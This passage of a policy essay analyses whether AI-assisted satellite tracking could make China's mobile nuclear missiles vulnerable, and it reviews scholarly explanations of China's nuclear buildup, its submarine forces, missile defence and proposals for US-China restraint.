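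The circle overstates the area to be searched, because heavy trucks mostly need roads. After half an hour, a launcher on a single road with no junctions could only be along a 60-kilometre stretch. But a launcher that reaches a tunnel during those 30 minutes disappears from view, and the searcher then has to watch every exit for as long as the launcher stays inside.

The relevant delay runs from the last sighting to the weapon's arrival. If the decision takes 15 minutes and the flight another 15, cutting the decision to 90 seconds would reduce the total from 30 minutes to 16.5. The area where the launcher could be would shrink from 2,830 square kilometres to about 855, which is still a circle 33 kilometres across. To narrow the area further, the attacker would have to track the launcher during the flight and send the weapon new coordinates, or already have an armed aircraft nearby.

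Keeping watch on mobile missiles takes many satellites, because a satellite in low orbit sees any one place only briefly before it moves on. If each satellite gave two useful looks a day, 24 evenly spaced satellites would provide a look every half hour, and 144 would provide one every five minutes. Clouds block ordinary cameras. Radar works through clouds and at night, but steep mountains cast shadows in radar images, which may hide a truck in a deep valley.

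AI can help a great deal to analyze images. It can compare a new image with the last one, detect that a truck has gone and predict which roads it could have taken. Decoys make this harder. If China had 100 real launchers and 400 decoys, a program that correctly dismissed 90 percent of the decoys would still leave 40 of them on the target list. If it also wrongly dismissed 5 percent of the real launchers, five would drop off the list without anyone knowing which ones.

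Tracking software also depends on its training data. A Chinese observer cited by the Jamestown Foundation warns that scarce training data could make AI unreliable in the nuclear field, though the warning concerns command systems, not satellite images. Software trained on launchers in parades and exercises could have a similar problem when finding them under wartime camouflage. *PLA Daily* has described how an opponent could show or hide information according to how a model weighs it, and China could use that method to protect its own launchers.

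All this assumes that the launchers have left their bases. A truck parked in a known garage does not need tracking, so mobile missiles are safest after they disperse. But an opponent may interpret dispersal as preparation for an attack. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American research institute FPRI, warns that most studies use narrow measures of performance and so overlook how these missiles affect crisis management. It also reports that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their spending on finding them.

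### Why 99 percent may not be enough

If an attacker could find and destroy each launcher with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of 100 launchers survived would be p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

At 99 percent, the attacker would face a 63 percent chance that at least one launcher survived, and its missile might carry several warheads. An American president would have little reason to accept those odds unless nuclear war already seemed unavoidable. But a Chinese planner could still be alarmed by the 37 percent chance that no launcher survived.

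If each surviving launcher fired one warhead, and missile defences had an independent 50 percent chance of stopping each warhead, the chance that none got through would rise further, from 37 to about 61 percent.

Real failures would not be independent. Suppose a surveillance network works perfectly 99 times out of 100 and fails completely the other time, for example because of jamming or new camouflage that fools every sensor. Each launcher still has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed. But the chance that all 100 are destroyed is now 99 percent, compared with 37 percent if failures were independent, and there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 survive. Shared failures can thus make complete success more likely but the remaining risk much worse.

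China's launchers could also share a weakness. Chinese analysts fear that AI-assisted cyberattacks could disrupt nuclear infrastructure, according to the Jamestown Foundation. An intrusion into a network that records every launcher's position would endanger all of them at once. Neither side can rehearse the whole attack, so an American commander would have to trust an estimate of 99 percent that nobody had tested against real Chinese launchers in a war. A Chinese planner would face the same problem when working out how many launchers would survive.

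### Lieber and Press against Wu

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that nuclear forces were becoming easier to destroy because more accurate weapons had reduced the value of hardened shelters and better sensors had reduced the value of concealment. As their example for mobile missiles, they modelled surveillance of North Korea's road network and found that radar satellites and drones together could observe most of it.

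North Korea is a favourable case for the attacker because it is small and drones can see far into it from outside its airspace. China has about 80 times the area, and much of its interior lies far beyond the view of any aircraft offshore. Even after observing a road, the attacker has to recognise the launcher, keep sight of it and hit it in time. The study gives good reason to think that concealment is becoming harder, but its North Korean result doesn't carry over to China.

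Wu Riqiang, who also estimated the noise of the Type 094, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020). In the model, an enemy strikes first and China retaliates with its remaining weapons. The result depends on how many weapons survive and how many of those get past missile defences. He found that successful Chinese retaliation had been, and still was, far from assured.

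Wu argued that China had set itself a low standard for deterrence, and he did not conclude that deterrence had failed. In his account, China relied on "first-strike uncertainty," meaning that an attacker who cannot be sure of destroying every weapon may be deterred even if the attack would probably succeed. The 63 percent chance of a survivor in the calculation above is an example.

Lieber and Press treat vulnerability as a growing danger that new technology creates, whereas Wu says China has lived with it for decades. If Wu is right, a modest improvement in tracking need not undermine deterrence, because Beijing never relied on being certain it could retaliate. To undermine deterrence, AI would have to remove most of the attacker's doubt, or Chinese leaders would have to believe that it had. Those leaders might also now want more certainty than they once accepted.

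Both studies describe an older force. Zhang (2026) notes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. An attacker now has many more targets to deal with at once.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 was a recent test of missile hunting. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, finds that Israel greatly reduced Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles by combining intelligence, unconventional operations and ordinary military force. It also cites Ukraine's attacks on Russian strategic bombers, and concludes that mobile nuclear forces have to withstand a rapidly changing threat. It argues that China's emphasis on silos leaves its forces much more vulnerable to a disarming strike in the near term than the number of warheads suggests.

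The Iranian case only partly supports the fear. Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at Israel during that war. Israel could withstand conventional warheads, but a few nuclear ones would have been catastrophic. China is also almost six times as large as Iran and has much stronger air defences. Israel used several methods together, so it is unclear from its success how much AI contributed.

The boldest forecasts depend on technology that does not yet exist. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could allow one nuclear power to disarm another. Pimpale's longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI would have to speed up military research and make large structures in space much cheaper. Satellites could then locate mobile launchers and submarines, more precise missiles could strike them with fewer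 deaths, and defences could intercept the missiles that escaped.

Cheaper launches and hardware would make a constellation of 144 satellites much easier to build. AI has also advanced so fast that it would be unwise to dismiss the forecast just because nobody can do this today. But China could use the years of construction to add decoys, dig tunnels or find ways to blind the satellites. An attacker would also need the sensors, missiles and defences all to work on the same day.

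In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued that the most important question about AI's effect on global security is whether it can undermine nuclear deterrence. They warned that AI could spur arms races, encourage riskier nuclear postures and dangerously shorten response times. A government that expects its launchers to become visible in ten years has to decide now what to build, long before it can know whether that forecast is right.

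## From doubts about retaliation to an arms race

A government that doubts its second strike can try to restore it by building more warheads so that more survive an attack, digging more silos so that the enemy has more to hit, or putting more missiles on submarines. It can also build satellites and radars that detect an attack early enough to launch its own missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive. China has taken steps toward all of these since 2019. Each measure would also help a country that wanted more than the ability to retaliate, and Beijing explains so little that Washington has to guess at its aims.

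### The growth of the arsenal since 2019

In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Hui Zhang puts China's arsenal in 2019 at about 290 warheads, fewer than half of which could have hit the American mainland. The present estimate is about 620, so the arsenal has a little more than doubled. Zhao writes in *Foreign Affairs* that it has almost tripled, mostly because the American government figures he cites started lower, in the low 200s.

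The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Starting from 620, China would have to add about 95 a year for four years. SIPRI's estimate rose by only about 20 in the year to January 2026, and at that pace China would have about 700 in 2030. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon simply extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. The Pentagon has since reported slower production, and its recent reports omit an earlier projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, so the forecast is possible, but only if production speeds up again.

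American alarm began well before that. In 2021, after the Pentagon raised its estimate and China tested a hypersonic glider, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, spoke of another "Sputnik moment". His deputy, General John Hyten, called China's pace "stunning". Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, considers such language misleading because the United States has far more nuclear weapons and will keep that lead. Even 1,500 Chinese warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile. Some American officers reply that the number of weapons deployed and ready to fire matters more than the total.

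### Silos and launch on warning

The roughly 320 new silos protect China's missiles by their number. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each would need 640. If China had loaded only 100 silos and kept secret which ones, the attacker would still need all 640, or more than six for every missile destroyed. The silos' locations are already known, so better satellites and image-analysis software would add little to finding them. But they might reveal a crew loading a missile, and the attacker would need two fewer warheads for each silo they showed to be empty.

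The secrecy that protects the missiles also worries American planners. If China put a missile in every silo, these fields would hold 320 warheads with one per missile, or 960 with three. A cautious planner prepares for the larger number, even though a field of mostly empty silos might be enough for retaliation.

According to Zhang, the Pentagon also says that China has begun to build a launch-on-warning capability. China would not need to hide missiles that it could launch before the enemy's warheads land. But crews would have to keep warheads on the missiles, and China has traditionally stored the two separately. Chinese leaders could call such a launch retaliation, since the enemy had fired first, but if the warning were false, China would have started a nuclear war despite its no-first-use pledge. Outside observers also can't tell whether a missile is on alert to launch on warning or to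 strike first.

### Eight to fifteen submarines and 24 escorts

The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* shows how a modest aim at sea could require a large fleet. Zhu Chenghu, a retired Chinese major general, argued that China needs three to five SSBNs on patrol at all times to deter a nuclear first strike. Zhao calculates that China would need about eight to fifteen to keep that many at sea, or roughly three for each one on patrol, because submarines spend much of their lives in maintenance. With 12 missiles each, fifteen boats would carry 180 missiles, compared with 72 on the present six. Such a fleet would be much larger than Britain's or France's and might be larger than America's.

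Zhu was not stating government policy, and China has built more slowly than such officers wanted. In 2014 Rear Admiral Yin Zhuo, also retired, said China would need at least eight SSBNs within eight to twelve years, but twelve years later it has six.

A larger Chinese fleet would also require more American submarines to track it. The American rule of thumb is five attack submarines for each SSBN tracked, so three to five Chinese patrols would occupy 15 to 25 American boats. The US Navy raised its goal from 48 attack submarines to 66 in 2016, and American shipyards were already struggling to build enough. Zhao could not establish whether Chinese SSBNs had anything to do with the higher goal. He worried that neither side could be confident of winning this contest. With China unsure that its submarines would escape and the United States unsure that it had enough boats to follow them, both had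 a reason to expand their shipyards.

He also feared that China would respond to American pressure with more submarines and longer-range missiles before it had learned to build quiet submarines. That is close to what has happened. Kristensen and colleagues report that China is fitting the longer-range JL-3 missile to the noisy Type 094 submarine and building more boats of that class, alongside the new Type 096. This doesn't prove that American submarine hunting was the reason, since a navy that wanted its missiles to reach the United States would have extended their range anyway.

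The second calculation concerns escorts. Some Chinese analysts speculated that China would need two groups of warships to see its SSBNs safely through the First Island Chain in a crisis, one near the Okinawa Trough and the other in the western Pacific. Each group would have at least four destroyers or frigates. If only a third of such ships are available at a time, the navy needs

2 × 4 × 3 = 24 ships

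In 2018 China had 28 destroyers and 51 frigates, so this one task would have taken about 30 percent of the 79 ships. The source is a Chinese television programme from 2015, and the result depends heavily on how many ships are assumed to be available. If half could sail, 16 would be enough. But the estimate leaves out any forces needed to protect the escorts.

Japan could see even one group of four warships near Okinawa as a threat to its own waters, whatever the ships were guarding. The Soviet navy took this approach in the 1970s and came to treat protecting missile submarines as one of its most important missions. Zhao thought Beijing would be unwise to invest so much in protecting a force that Washington was not determined to eliminate.

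### Missile defence as a rival cause

Warheads that survive an attack still have to get past missile defences, which Zhao ranks above other American capabilities among China's worries. Better defences and better detection both increase the number of warheads China needs. Suppose it wants ten to reach their targets. If s is the fraction that survives a first strike, and d the fraction of the survivors that defences stop, it needs

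N = 10 / (s × (1 − d))

If 10 percent of the warheads survive and defences stop half of those, N is 200. N doubles to 400 if better surveillance cuts survival to 5 percent, or if survival stays at 10 percent but better defences stop 75 percent of the surviving warheads. These figures are invented, but they show why nobody can tell from the number of warheads alone which American capability China is responding to.

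The type of weapon China chose is better evidence. In *Political Drivers*, Zhao points out that silos are an expensive way to counter missile defence. China could have built manoeuvring missiles, added decoys, or fired from directions that American radars cover poorly. Russia, which has the same worry, concentrated on unusual new delivery systems, although it already had a large arsenal and a treaty limited its numbers. Zhao accepts that a large number of silos may be particularly useful against a disarming first strike. His objection therefore weakens the case that missile defence was the main cause, but fear of detection and counterforce remains a plausible explanation.

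Missile defence still contributes to this cycle. Zhao notes in *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability* that many American military experts and some officials accept that missile defence has encouraged China to modernise its nuclear forces. By contrast, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, NIPP (2025), argues that the United States needs stronger national missile defence because China has become a nuclear near-peer. In 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a much larger missile defence project. An expert comment in Wired-Gov's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) says the project threatens to fuel a new arms race.

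### Zhao's political explanation

By 2024 Zhao no longer thought that military technology explained most of the buildup. He still listed American surveillance, especially from space, among the things that could make Chinese weapons more vulnerable, but he judged such factors "unlikely the main drivers". One of his four reasons was the poor fit between silos and missile defence.

Another reason was the pace of China's expansion. American capabilities had improved gradually and fairly openly, and China had not expanded much after Ronald Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983 or after George W. Bush left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. Then it began three silo fields at once, although it had always introduced new weapons step by step. Zhao also observed that China's nuclear experts seemed surprised. Shortly before foreign researchers found the silos, senior experts,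 including some in the military, were still arguing that the deterrent was largely credible. His last reason was Beijing's reaction to the discovery. State media said the silos were windmills, and officials later spoke of "reliability and safety". If American weapons were the cause, Zhao argued, the government had good reason to say so and put pressure on Washington.

The last two points are weaker than the first two. Civilian experts may not have seen the military's own estimates of how many missiles would survive, and a government has a reason to say nothing about its silos if it wants to keep an attacker guessing. The experts' surprise is better evidence about who made the decision. Zhao concludes that only the top leadership could have ordered such a break with the tradition of a small arsenal.

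Zhao explains China's nuclear expansion by the political value that every Chinese leader since Mao has seen in nuclear weapons. Mao complained in 1964 that imperialist countries looked down on China because it had no atomic bombs. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without them China would not have counted as a major power, and in 2016 Xi Jinping called them a "strategic pillar" of its great-power status. In Zhao's account, Xi expected tension with Washington to grow, ordered an expansion, and sped it up as relations got worse. Xi wanted a force that would change how Americans saw the balance of power and persuade them to live with China's political system.

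In his 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, Zhao writes that the Chinese government believes a stronger arsenal will make American officials treat China as a peer and keep away from its core interests. He says its clearest commitment to faster expansion came in early 2021, after the first Trump administration had attacked China's political system during the pandemic. American interventions in Venezuela and Iran in 2026 then reminded Beijing that Washington still overthrows authoritarian governments, and many Chinese strategists think it does so when the target is weak. Meanwhile, Washington has become more careful about Taiwan, which Beijing takes as proof that expanding its arsenal works.

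This is weak evidence, because Trump wants business deals with China and Zhao himself says the United States is becoming less willing to take risks for other countries. Washington might have been just as careful if China had 300 warheads. Zhao also thinks the policy is self-defeating, because China's refusal to negotiate strengthens the Americans who want more weapons. In February 2026 the United States declined to renew New START, its arms treaty with Russia, since it did not want limits that excluded China.

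Zhao later revised how much weight he gave to the causes behind the arsenal as a whole, but his earlier work had already raised explanations other than fear of detection. In *Tides of Change* he wondered whether the submarine programme followed a clear strategy or just the available money and the navy's interests. Zhao (2020), in *Managing the Sino-American Dispute Over Missile Defense*, described Chinese supporters of expansion who believed that only a larger arsenal could prevent a war with Washington. Fear of detection can still explain why a navy wants escorts or a missile force wants early warning, but in his later view it doesn't explain why China began building so much so quickly.

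Once the leadership had approved expansion, the armed forces had more freedom to decide what to build. Zhao sees growing military interest in "escalation management", the ability to answer a limited nuclear strike with a limited one and so control how far a war goes. In *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China*, Zhao (2022) warned that this aim would make competition much harder to contain than seeking a basic second strike would. A country has a second strike once enough of its warheads would survive to do terrible damage, but to manage escalation it must be able to answer each of its opponent's options, and the opponent can keep adding more.

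### A change of adversary

Hui Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources that Western scholars have seldom used, gives technology a larger role. He argues that China has always matched its force to the country its leaders saw as the main threat. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could hit back at Soviet cities, it stopped building and stopped producing material for warheads, even though it could hardly retaliate against the United States. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and by Zhang's account it set the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. The existing force was too small to meet the same standard against the United States, mainly because American counterforce and missile defences threatened its survival.

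This answers part of Zhao's argument about pace. If the United States was almost an ally in 1983, China had little reason to respond to Reagan's missile defences. The same technology became alarming when the relationship changed. The year 2002 is harder for Zhang to explain by missile defence alone, but it also came before the change of adversary.

The two accounts overlap more than their emphasis suggests, because identifying the enemy is a political judgement. They differ on what would slow the buildup. Zhang thinks its extent will depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons Washington chooses to build. If Zhao is right, American restraint in building these would help less unless Chinese leaders also stopped seeing the United States as a threat to their rule.

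On either account, AI is unlikely to have started the buildup. If Zhang's dates are right, China had decided the size of the new force years before the studies in which Chinese researchers warn about AI-assisted tracking. AI could still affect how far the buildup goes, particularly if Chinese leaders come to doubt that their mobile missiles can stay hidden.

### The American suspicion of coercion

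Some American officials and analysts see the same buildup as preparation for nuclear threats against China's neighbours, or for a limited nuclear war. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao describes a common American assumption that China, like any nuclear power, would make such threats when it stood to gain from them. Under this assumption, if China were losing a conventional war, it would threaten to escalate to make the United States back down.

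Zhao writes in Foreign Affairs that Chinese strategists expect their conventional forces to be superior in East Asia and the United States to remain the stronger nuclear power, so nuclear escalation would shift a war from China's area of strength to America's. American officials are much less sure that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would succeed, and they fear that if it failed, Beijing would drop its no-first-use pledge.

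The dual-purpose DF-26 missile adds to the suspicion, because China has never said how many of them have a nuclear role. The Pentagon also reports that China is probably developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons, which would suit a limited strike better than destroying a city. This is some evidence that China is interested in options beyond basic retaliation, though not that it plans to use nuclear weapons first.

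A purely retaliatory force could also help an aggressor. If China's second strike were secure enough to rule out American nuclear escalation, conventional forces alone would decide a war over Taiwan. Taiwan and its friends therefore have reason to worry about survivable Chinese missiles even if Beijing keeps its no-first-use pledge. Zhao recognises this and recommends that Beijing reassure the region about how it intends to use its conventional forces if it wants others to accept a more stable nuclear relationship.

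### Zhao's remedies at sea

During the Cold War, scholars proposed treaties to ban active sonar, create sanctuaries for missile submarines or limit the number of attack submarines. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union took them up. Inspectors could not have verified compliance with some of the proposals without learning where the submarines were, and others would have restricted freedom of navigation or favoured one side. Zhao therefore starts with smaller steps in *Tides of Change*.

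Above all, Zhao asks Washington to declare that it will not conduct strategic ASW against China. If a public statement is too difficult, American leaders could say it privately, or at least acknowledge that Chinese SSBNs contribute to stability. American governments have avoided such language partly because allies might conclude that the United States would no longer run nuclear risks for them. Beijing also could not verify the promise, because a submarine protecting an aircraft carrier uses the same sonar as one hunting an SSBN, and both keep their positions secret.

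One of Zhao's supporting proposals partly avoids this problem. The United States could avoid sending large anti-submarine forces into the South China Sea when it has no carrier or other valuable ship there to protect. China can see carriers and patrol aircraft, so it could judge for itself whether Washington was complying. But it still could not see American attack submarines, which are the greatest danger to the SSBNs.

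China could make its ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) easier to distinguish from its other submarines by giving them their own port. Only France does this, at Brest, while Britain, India, Russia and the United States all base theirs with other vessels. Zhao did not expect China to separate its SSBNs, and being easier to recognise would also make them easier to target. He suggests a smaller step, that Chinese attack submarines should not carry devices that imitate the sound of SSBNs, though nobody could verify that either.

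For China, Zhao recommended a fleet of four or five SSBNs without continuous patrols. He saw no realistic danger of a nuclear attack without warning, and a crisis would give China time to send the submarines to sea. In peacetime, they could sometimes patrol without warheads, or even without missiles, because an enemy would have to assume that they were on board. A sudden departure in a crisis could look like preparation for war, so Zhao suggested making peacetime patrols irregular and hiding departures, for example by using the reported underwater exits of the Hainan base. This might work, but it would require China to conceal more, while Zhao also wants it to be more open.

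China could train spare crews and keep shipyards ready to build more boats in case the threat grew. Unless China explained this spare capacity, foreign observers would take it as a sign of a large expansion. They reached that conclusion in 2016, when a local television station showed a new assembly hall at the Huludao shipyard, which builds China's nuclear submarines. Zhao cites later research suggesting that the hall was probably for commercial ships. He asks Beijing to explain how it works out the number of submarines it needs, but not to publish the number it plans. China has since expanded its fleet beyond five boats and is building more, so this advice has had no visible effect.

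Zhao also wants rules for encounters with unmanned craft. Under the 2014 agreement between the two militaries, commanders should avoid an "unsafe approach", but the term isn't defined, and the existing rules rely on somebody on board to answer signals. He proposed that the two governments first settle the legal status of drones and when another navy may touch them, and that their officers practice encounters in joint tabletop exercises. This seems the most practical of his naval proposals. Both countries now operate such craft and could lose them, and a rule against seizing a drone on the surface would be fairly easy to check. Underwater, though, either side may be unwilling to admit that its drone was there. Zhao hoped for agreement before underwater drones became common, and there is little time left for that.

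### Limits on short-range weapons, and talks

In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao sees little prospect of arms control agreements in the foreseeable future, and looks instead for specific steps on openness, signalling and restraint across six areas, including no first use, missile defence and outer space. He also asks each government to examine the downsides of its own policies before it assumes the worst about the other's. This advice is modest, but it doesn't depend on inspections or on the other side acting first.

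The Foreign Affairs essay proposes a more specific bargain, in which Washington would limit the short-range nuclear weapons it places in Asia, and China would limit its comparable forces and disclose more about them. Outside experts assign about 100 nuclear warheads to 300 DF-26 launchers, but the number would be 300 if every launcher had a nuclear role and one warhead. A Chinese declaration could narrow that gap of 200, which is about a third of China's estimated arsenal. Verification would be difficult because a satellite photograph of a launcher doesn't show which warhead its missile carries, and inspectors close enough to find out would also learn where China keeps its mobile missiles.

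Chinese officials have told American counterparts that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before they address nuclear issues. Wu (2025) argues in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* that China should now change its approach to arms control and that the United States can help. But Xi has purged many senior officers of the force that operates most of China's nuclear missiles, and Zhao thinks the remaining generals are increasingly afraid to support anything as politically risky as arms control. In *Political Drivers* he urges Beijing to review its nuclear policy more rigorously and let its experts speak candidly, which would require Xi to relax controls that he has strengthened for years.

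Some of the discussion has moved to unofficial meetings, where academics and former officials can explain why a silo field or a new sonar network frightens them, without committing their governments. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and a Harvard research project held one on strategic stability in July 2025, according to the American Academy's *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026).
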